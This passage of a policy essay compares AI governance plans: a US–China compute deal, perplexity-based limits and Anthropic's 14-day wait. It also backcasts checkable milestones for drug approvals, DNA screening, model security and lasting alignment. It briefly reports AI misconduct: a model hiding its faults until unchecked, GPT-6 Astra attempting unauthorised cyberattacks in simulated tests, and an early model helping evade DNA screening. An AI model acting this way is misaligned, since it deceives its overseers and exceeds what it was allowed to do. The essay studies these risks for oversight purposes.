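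A commenter replied that some experiments take a week no matter how many chips a company has. Amodei makes the same point about the speed of the outside world, and it makes 14 hours unlikely. But even a few weeks would leave governments very little time to react.

The plan relies on destroying compute to prevent this, and Davidson doubts that governments would go through with it. Nuclear deterrence can work without either side firing. Here, a government that caught its rival cheating would have to destroy the rival's data centres, knowing that it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could replace them, which by then would make up most of the economy. Davidson suggests programming AI to bomb the data centres without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but it would give AI the kind of decision that opponents of handover most want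 people to keep.

He leans towards freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly, though he isn't sure this is safer, because with plenty of chips companies can run large models that reason in readable text, which makes them easier to monitor. *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide to the scenario, reports Larsen's view that building more data centres makes sense only if scaling quickly has big benefits, inspectors can verify what the data centres do, and the threat to destroy them is reliable. Davidson's argument is mostly about whether that threat is reliable, and promises from future presidents do little to answer it.

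Nate Soares of MIRI, by contrast, thinks the plan doesn't go far enough. He thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and push ahead anyway, so governments should shut down advanced AI research altogether. The authors call this Plan S. They are sympathetic, but expect that even a good version could collapse within a decade or so and restart the race. They concede that anyone who thinks a shutdown agreement would be stable, and that more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety, should prefer Plan S.

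A reader of the AI Futures Project blog argued that China might also join the deal just to slow America down, while continuing its own work in secret. The scenario gives a secret project less than a 10% chance of winning. It argues that China would want the deal because it is behind, and a tie is better than losing. In the podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly while the Soviets spied on the Manhattan Project. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

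The technology writer Ramez Naam considers the plan well-intentioned but authoritarian, and says it violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments. The plan has some protection against authoritarianism, since the public could inspect the research and several countries would have comparable AI. But two governments would still monitor the world's advanced chips, which people who don't expect superintelligence soon would see as a major intrusion with no benefit.

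Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a way around that disagreement. Both camps would agree now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Sceptics could sign because they expect these events never to happen, and worriers because they expect them to. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have ignored many earlier red lines. His doubt is a good reason to write the slowdown into law in advance.

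### What if 2029 is too late?

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that every author now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a lot. The update gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Under Plan A, the president would make the deal in 2029, and the world would reach expert-level AI in the mid-2030s, under inspection, and pause there. The new forecasts make this timing awkward, because companies could well pass that level before the 2028 election. Even if engineers started work on the monitoring equipment today, they would finish between December 2027 and December 2028.

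Only the crude parts could still come in time. A halt like the one in the scenario's 2029 would need a list of data centres and physical inspections, but not digital access. The United States could also regulate its own companies without waiting for China. Both steps would need the present administration to act, and it has so far preferred voluntary testing. Shorter forecasts may make leaders more willing to act, but they also leave little time for the careful version.

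### Limits from the companies

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November has a similar aim but much less detail. AI could exceed human ability only up to agreed limits, which would rise as companies showed that they had adequate safeguards. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman suggest a yardstick from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text.

To measure perplexity, researchers give the model a text and record the probability it assigns to each actual next word. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). Lower is better: a model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Perplexity takes little computation and usually improves smoothly as companies train larger models on more data, which makes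 it attractive for tracking how fast models improve.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more *reinforcement learning*. This training rewards a model for completing tasks, and can make it much better at them without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached its limit could therefore keep making its models more capable. Kaplan works for a competitor, but anyone with the two companies' models could check his argument.

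Perplexity is also an odd way to measure how far AI exceeds people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that humans were worse than even fairly small language models at predicting the next piece of text. By that measure AI passed us years ago, but we can infer little from it about whether a model can run a company or design a weapon. OpenAI could combine perplexity with a second measure, such as results on tasks that outside testers keep secret, so that it would be hard to game both at once.

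OpenAI's 2023 *Governance of superintelligence* had already suggested that the world might agree to cap how fast the most advanced AI improves each year. It also said that people everywhere should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but that OpenAI didn't yet know how to arrange this. In the 2026 proposal, the companies would agree on the limits.

Amodei has also called for a "speed limit", and announced a 14-day wait before new models are used to improve later ones. How much this slows progress depends on how fast research is going. Older models could carry on research during the wait, so it would hold back less than a complete halt. At the pace Altman once imagined, with ten years of research in a month, a complete 14-day halt would hold back more than four and a half years of progress. Two weeks is enough to catch faults that show up quickly in tests, but it does little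 about Kokotajlo's main worry, which is a model that hides its faults until it no longer needs to.

### Two backcasts without a treaty

In 2024 Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote an early backcast called *The Checklist*, which lists what a company like his would have to get right for superhuman AI to go well. He divided the work into three periods: before AI can replace human researchers, while it does much of the safety research itself, and after it becomes broadly superhuman. He thought a company that reached the last period without solving the main safety problems would probably not recover from a serious mistake, so most of the list covers earlier work, such as protecting model weights from theft and testing for dangerous abilities. Bowman linked many of these tasks to Anthropic's safety policy, which the company can rewrite.

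Bowman and the AI Futures Project chose their own target futures, whereas Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, let a workshop group choose. The workshop was about how openly companies should release AI models, a debate in which large technology firms have set most of the terms. Participants from several sectors and disciplines described futures they wanted and AI's place in them, then worked backwards to the actions and research that could lead there.

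The participants' broad hopes ran into trouble when they tried to turn them into actions. Smith and colleagues found four disagreements:

- whether openness is a goal in itself or a means to something else
- whether to open up more systems or to make sure people can really use them
- whether openness should be compulsory or depend on conditions
- whether it is enough without good governance

Plan A takes a side on several of these by requiring companies to publish their algorithms but not their weights. It could do this in a paragraph because it didn't need a group's agreement. The workshop's participants were leaders in their fields, though, so the exercise falls short of asking the public.

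### The five tests

The table separates three of Plan A's milestones, because they do very differently on the tests of a checkable milestone.

| Milestone | Indicator | Threshold | Date | Independent verifier | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: find the chips | Share of AI chips in audited sites | About 98.5% | Around 2030 | The rival government's inspectors | The deal fails, and with it the new data centres |
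| Plan A: pause at expert level | Ability of the best models | "Top human experts", with no agreed score | Mid-2030s | Both governments and the public | The same |
| Plan A: hand over limited powers | Alignment | "Very certain" | About 2040, or later | Many observers, but no test for them to apply | The pause continues |
| OpenAI's limits | Perplexity, as a suggestion | For companies to agree | None fixed | For companies to agree | No step up without safeguards |
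| Amodei's speed limit | No agreed measure | No agreed number | None agreed | None agreed | None agreed |
| Anthropic's wait | Days before a new model helps to improve others | 14 | Each new model | Would need the company's records | None in law |
| *The Checklist* | Varies by task | Mostly in Anthropic's policy | Follows capability, not the calendar | Mostly the company | Depends on Anthropic's policy |
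| Openness workshop | No agreed measure of openness | None without a measure | None binding | None appointed | None; participants couldn't bind anyone |

Only the chip count has both a numerical threshold and an independent verifier, and it exists only in a scenario. Plan A's later milestones have many verifiers but no precise criteria for them to check. Anthropic's wait has a clear threshold, the point when a model first works on its successor, but outsiders can't see when that happens.

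That would be fairly easy to fix. Anthropic already plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. It could show them the date each model finished training and the date staff first used it to improve another model, so that they could calculate the time between the two.

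## What safety milestones follow from a company's essay?

Plan A is meant as a plan, and the companies' essays contain nothing as precise as its chip count. But anyone can take a promise from an essay and work backwards to milestones. The health promise in *Machines of Loving Grace* suits this best because Amodei attached numbers to it. He did not propose the milestones below. They illustrate the method, and a specialist might well choose different thresholds.

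### A count of new medicines

Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which could mean between 5 times the normal speed (50 years in 10) and 20 times (100 years in 5).

New medicines are the easiest kind of progress to count. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 58 in 2025, 46 through its drug centre and 12 through the centre that handles vaccines and cell and gene therapies, which include several of the techniques Amodei is most excited about.

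| Reading of the promise | Speed-up | New medicines in total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years in 10 | 5 times | 2,900 | 290 |
| 50 years in 5 | 10 times | 2,900 | 580 |
| 100 years in 10 | 10 times | 5,800 | 580 |
| 100 years in 5 | 20 times | 5,800 | 1,160 |

The backcast also needs a starting date. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the trend behind AI's progress continued "for only a year or two longer", so I assume it arrives on 1 January 2028. The least demanding end state would then be 2,900 new medicines by the end of 2037.

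A drug count alone is a poor measure of health. A cancer drug that adds a few weeks of life counts as much as a cure, and companies could raise the total with minor variations on existing drugs. The end state therefore needs a second indicator, such as the cancer death rate. That rate now falls about 2% a year. At five times the normal speed, it would fall almost 10% a year (1 − 0.98⁵), and at 20 times, about 33%. The death rate is much harder to game, but it responds slowly to new treatments.

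The number of approvals also varies a lot from year to year, even without AI. BioCentury's *FDA approves seven NMEs in December* (2026) gives the drug centre's totals as 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024. FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 by 9 October, a pace of about 60 for the year. One good year therefore wouldn't show that AI had helped, but several years above 100 would be hard to explain as chance.

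### What today's trials allow

Before approval, a medicine normally goes through three phases of human trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the FDA's rough figures:

| Phase | What it tests | People | Length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and dose | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Whether it seems to work | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
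| 3 | Whether it beats the alternative | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

The three phases together take roughly two to seven years. If four years is typical, approvals would stay near 58 a year until the end of 2031, because the new AI-designed medicines would still be in trials. About 2,670 medicines would then have to be approved in the last six years, or 445 a year. On the fastest reading, with 5,800 medicines in five years, almost 5,600 would have to be approved in the fifth year.

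So the fast reading fails unless trials become much shorter, as Amodei assumes they will. He allows about a year per drug from start to finish, and thinks scientists will need only "a few tries" to get a treatment right. If trials took four years, scientists could finish one try in five years and two in ten years.

AI has not shortened the process much yet. According to IntuitionLabs (2026), no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October. It lists rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, as the most advanced candidate. Insilico Medicine, which makes the drug, treated the first Phase 3 patient in September. AIAIAI.FYI instead names zasocitinib, which is due for an FDA decision in early 2027. The company that discovered zasocitinib combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, so people disagree about whether it is an AI drug, a dispute that counting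 all new medicines avoids.

In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than others in Phase 1 but may not keep that advantage in Phase 2, where most drugs turn out not to work. In *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) describe a peer-reviewed paper that calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited", partly because AI-derived drugs stall in the same phase as other drugs.

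*AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) explains that AI improves fastest when it gets quick, cheap and reliable feedback. Chemists can quickly measure whether a molecule binds to its target, but only tests in patients can show whether it treats their disease, and "no amount of compute can make a neurodegenerative disease progress faster". Chemical databases already list more than a million molecules that act on some biological target, compared with a few thousand marketed drugs.

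This evidence is about today's tools, so it can't refute a forecast about powerful AI, which would plan and direct experiments as well as analyse the results. But it does suggest setting a milestone at Phase 2 of drug development. Shaywitz and his coauthors modelled equal improvements at each stage and found that a higher success rate around Phase 2 would help most. A suitable milestone is for half of the drugs that finish Phase 2 in 2032 to move on, up from about a third.

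Hospitals would also need more volunteers. At present success rates, about 1,000 drugs would have to enter Phase 3 each year to produce 290 approvals. Their trials would need between 300,000 and 3 million people, five times as many as today's approvals require. Doubling the Phase 3 success rate would halve the number of volunteers needed.

### Models that can direct research

The medicines Amodei envisions depend on AI that can run a research programme. Tests of knowledge no longer show whether a model can do that. In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert on its tests of biological knowledge.

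Newer tests are closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model must interpret raw data, because real experiments often fail or give ambiguous results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a cleverer design, in which the model can't have memorised the answers. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asked its model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis.

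Twenty-one results are too few for a milestone, because the margin of error on a success rate could be about 20 percentage points either way. With 500 results, it would be about four points. The milestone could be that by the end of 2028, a model predicts 500 unpublished results better than specialists in each field, in a test administered by a national science academy. Until a model passed, a scientist would have to approve every experiment it proposed.

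OpenAI uses these tests to look for dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones. A model that can plan the experiments for a vaccine may also be able to help someone make a virus more harmful. Safeguards against misuse therefore have to be in place before a model meets this milestone.

### Barriers to misuse

Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus usually needs synthetic DNA, which companies make to order. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) proposes that by 2030, more than 80% of suppliers should screen both their orders and their customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

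Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders and 90% of those catch a dangerous one. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of getting the order through. Three independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 63%, but they would also raise the chance that at least one supplier notices to 98%. Screening at this level therefore works only if suppliers report suspicious orders to the police as well as refusing them.

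Reaching 80% would take more than laws in the largest markets. Of the roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, 25% are in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the EU. Perfect compliance in all three would cover 69% of suppliers, so about a third of the rest would also have to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP has spoken to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool for roughly that reason.

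On 5 November 2026, the White House made the voluntary screening of DNA orders a requirement for scientists with federal life-science funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these scientists will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the suppliers and their screening tools. Violators could lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

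This almost passes the five tests of a checkable milestone, but the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and NIST's work depends on funding it may not get. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also objects that an attacker could buy many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers and join them together, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

Transparency about screening is also difficult, because IFP wants attackers to be unsure which suppliers screen, while scientists who must use certified suppliers need to know which ones are certified. To address this, NIST could publish the overall percentage and keep its test results for individual suppliers secret, though certification would still reveal some of the suppliers that screen.

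The backcast shows that a 2030 target is two years late if powerful AI could arrive in January 2028. The American policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and IFP says voluntary screening has not reached a critical mass. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, wrote that screening could also become less robust as technology advances. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds and promotes DNA screening, so they are admitting a weakness in their own approach.

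The models need safeguards too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how an outside test can help. An early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading DNA screening when OpenAI's external filters were switched off, though the model refused throughout with all its safeguards on. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test.

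That is a success for independent testing, but OpenAI chose both to grant access and to act on the result. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, and OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio follows a published standard for evaluators. xAI also uses outside testers. A milestone would add a consequence, such as a legal ban on releasing a model until it gives no dangerous help in the evaluator's hidden tests.

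### Stolen models

These safeguards are of little use if a thief can copy the model and remove them. OpenAI has described stronger encryption and tighter access for its most capable models, and says it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it tested protections against misuse and unauthorised actions. OpenAI set these requirements itself and decided when it had met them.

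In 2024 the research institute RAND defined five levels of security for AI models. The highest is meant to withstand most attacks by the most capable states. A milestone could require a company to reach the fourth level before it trains a model that might count as powerful AI. A government agency would hire hackers to spend six months trying to steal a decoy file that the company protects like a real model. If they succeeded, training would stop until the company fixed the weakness.

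It would be encouraging if the hired hackers failed, but a foreign intelligence service might still succeed, because it can spend years on the job and bribe an employee. The milestone can be checked, but reaching it would only partly meet the condition.

### Medicines for poor countries

Amodei hopes that half of the health benefits will reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. IFP notes that the COVID vaccine rollout, the fastest in history, still left low-income countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage. A delay that long would take up over 40% of the five years in Amodei's fastest timetable.

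One possible milestone is that, by 2032, low-income countries would have adequate supplies of new medicines on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines within 12 months of their first approval anywhere. The WHO would measure the delay. If a drug company missed the deadline, other manufacturers would automatically get a licence to make the medicine for those countries. Drug companies could agree to this in advance, in exchange for public research money or faster review. The milestone is easy to check, but drug companies would probably resist the penalty.

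### Good conduct that lasts

Amodei assumes that the AI is aligned, and this has to be true of later models as well as today's, because the later models will be more capable and will do more of the work unsupervised.

Recent evidence shows how difficult this is to establish. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier models in simulated cybersecurity tests. AISI ran the tests with the filters that block such attacks switched off. Both statements can be true, because a model can improve on most measures and get worse on one.

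A regulator could require each new model to do at least as well as its predecessor on hidden tests. That rule has an indicator, a threshold, a date and a verifier, and the consequence of failing could be a ban on release. If the rule had covered AISI's test, it would have blocked GPT-6 Astra. As with a would-be AI ruler, though, passing tests can't show how a model will behave when it has more power and people can no longer check its work.

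Another milestone could measure how quickly companies report the incidents that investigators later confirm. California's SB 53 generally gives them 15 days. A target of fewer reports would be worse, because it would reward companies for staying silent, as OpenAI did about the German wiki incident. Prompt reports would make failures easier to see, though they wouldn't show that the next model is safe.

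### The five tests

| Condition | Indicator and threshold | Date | Verifier | Consequence if missed | Present position | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better trials | 50% of drugs move on from Phase 2 | 2032 | FDA | Public funders shift money from drug design to disease biology | About 33% | Yes |
| AI that can direct research | Beats specialists on 500 unpublished results | End of 2028 | A science academy | Scientists approve every experiment | A pilot with 21 results | Yes |
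| DNA screening | 80% of suppliers screen; 90% of those catch test orders | End of 2027 | NIST and foreign counterparts | Suppliers can't sell to any buyer | Voluntary screening falls short; American rules in phases | Yes |
| Model safeguards | No dangerous help in hidden tests | Before each release | An outside evaluator | No release | GPT-6.2 Astra refused one such test after a fix | Yes, for the kinds of misuse tested |
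| Security against theft | Hired hackers fail for six months | Before training | A government agency | Training stops | Companies describe their own controls | Partly |
| Access for poor countries | Adequate supply within 12 months | 2032 | WHO | Other manufacturers get a licence | Over two years for COVID vaccines | Yes |
| Lasting good conduct | No measure covers future models | None | None possible yet | None | Tests of current models disagree | No |

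Most of the conditions yield checkable milestones, but missing one would have consequences only if someone passed laws or signed contracts that imposed them. The exception is the condition that the models' good conduct lasts, and the other conditions depend on it. If it isn't met, faster trials and cheap medicines won't make the future a good one.

### Altman's cheap superintelligence

Alignment, the first of Altman's two steps, has the same difficulty as Amodei's assumption. His other goals, that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated, are easier to turn into milestones.

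Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity, and says an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy enough electricity for almost 20,000 queries. One milestone could be that by 2035, a fixed set of tasks costs users no more than ten times the cost of the electricity it uses. Anyone can check the prices, but an auditor would need the companies' energy records to verify the electricity use.

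One milestone for wide availability could be that 80% of adults in low-income countries can use a model no more than a year behind the best, as measured by surveys. A milestone for concentration might be that no company has more than 25% of the world's AI computing power and no country more than 40%, which inspectors like those in Plan A could check by counting chips. Competition alone might bring prices down, but it wouldn't necessarily distribute the chips more widely, and no existing body could make a country give up its share.

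### Where the milestones agree and conflict

| Milestone | Amodei's health promise | Altman's cheap superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can do advanced research | Needs it | Needs it |
| Lasting good conduct | Assumes it | Puts it first, as alignment |
| DNA screening | Needs it | Needs it, since more people would have powerful tools |
| Secure models | Needs it | Fits wide use, but not wide ownership |
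| Low prices | Helpful | Essential |
| Many independent holders | Makes theft and misuse harder to prevent | Reduces concentration |
| Faster trials | Essential | Not needed |

The companies agree most clearly on DNA screening. Altman signed a public letter, which HEAL Security reprints, asking legislators to make screening mandatory for orders of synthetic DNA and for the equipment that makes it.

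The milestones conflict most over who may hold powerful models. If each organisation with a copy has an independent 2% chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 10% with five holders and about 64% with 50. Limiting the number of holders therefore reduces the risk of theft. But if only five companies hold superintelligence, they may have more power than any government can control, which Altman says he wants to avoid.

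Letting people use a model without holding a copy removes part of the conflict between wide access and security. Billions of people could use superintelligence through a website while a few well-guarded companies kept the models. But those companies could still raise the price, change how the models behave or cut off a country. Companies could instead publish the models for anyone to download, which would spread control but also let a terrorist remove the safeguards.

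OpenAI already limits use of its biology model, released in October, through what the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes as "trust-based access." This is sensible while DNA screening remains patchy, but it makes AI less widely available in the field where it might save the most lives. A fair compromise would be for OpenAI to state in advance which milestones must be met before it widens access. For example, it could open the model to any university laboratory once 80% of DNA suppliers pass NIST's tests. Researchers would then know what they were waiting for, and OpenAI couldn't keep the restrictions indefinitely just because they were profitable.

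### Are shared milestones the safest targets?

There is a good case for starting with milestones that several visions share. People who disagree about the long-term goal can still work on them together, and a change of government or company strategy is less likely to waste the effort. DNA screening, for example, would be useful whether superintelligence arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never.

But a milestone isn't safe just because several visions share it. Almost every company vision depends on AI that can do advanced research, and that milestone creates much of the danger if it comes before the barriers to misuse. Amodei and Altman may also agree because they share an interest or a blind spot. For instance, neither vision depends on the public consenting to superintelligence, so a list of shared milestones would omit public consent.

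A better rule is to choose milestones that would still be worth reaching if the rest of the vision failed. DNA screening, protection against theft and quicker access to medicines all meet this test. AI that can direct research meets it only if the barriers come first. Only one of the two backcasts includes a limit on how much computing power one company controls, but that limit could still be worth having if alignment proved harder than both men hope, because it would reduce the damage from a single company's mistake.
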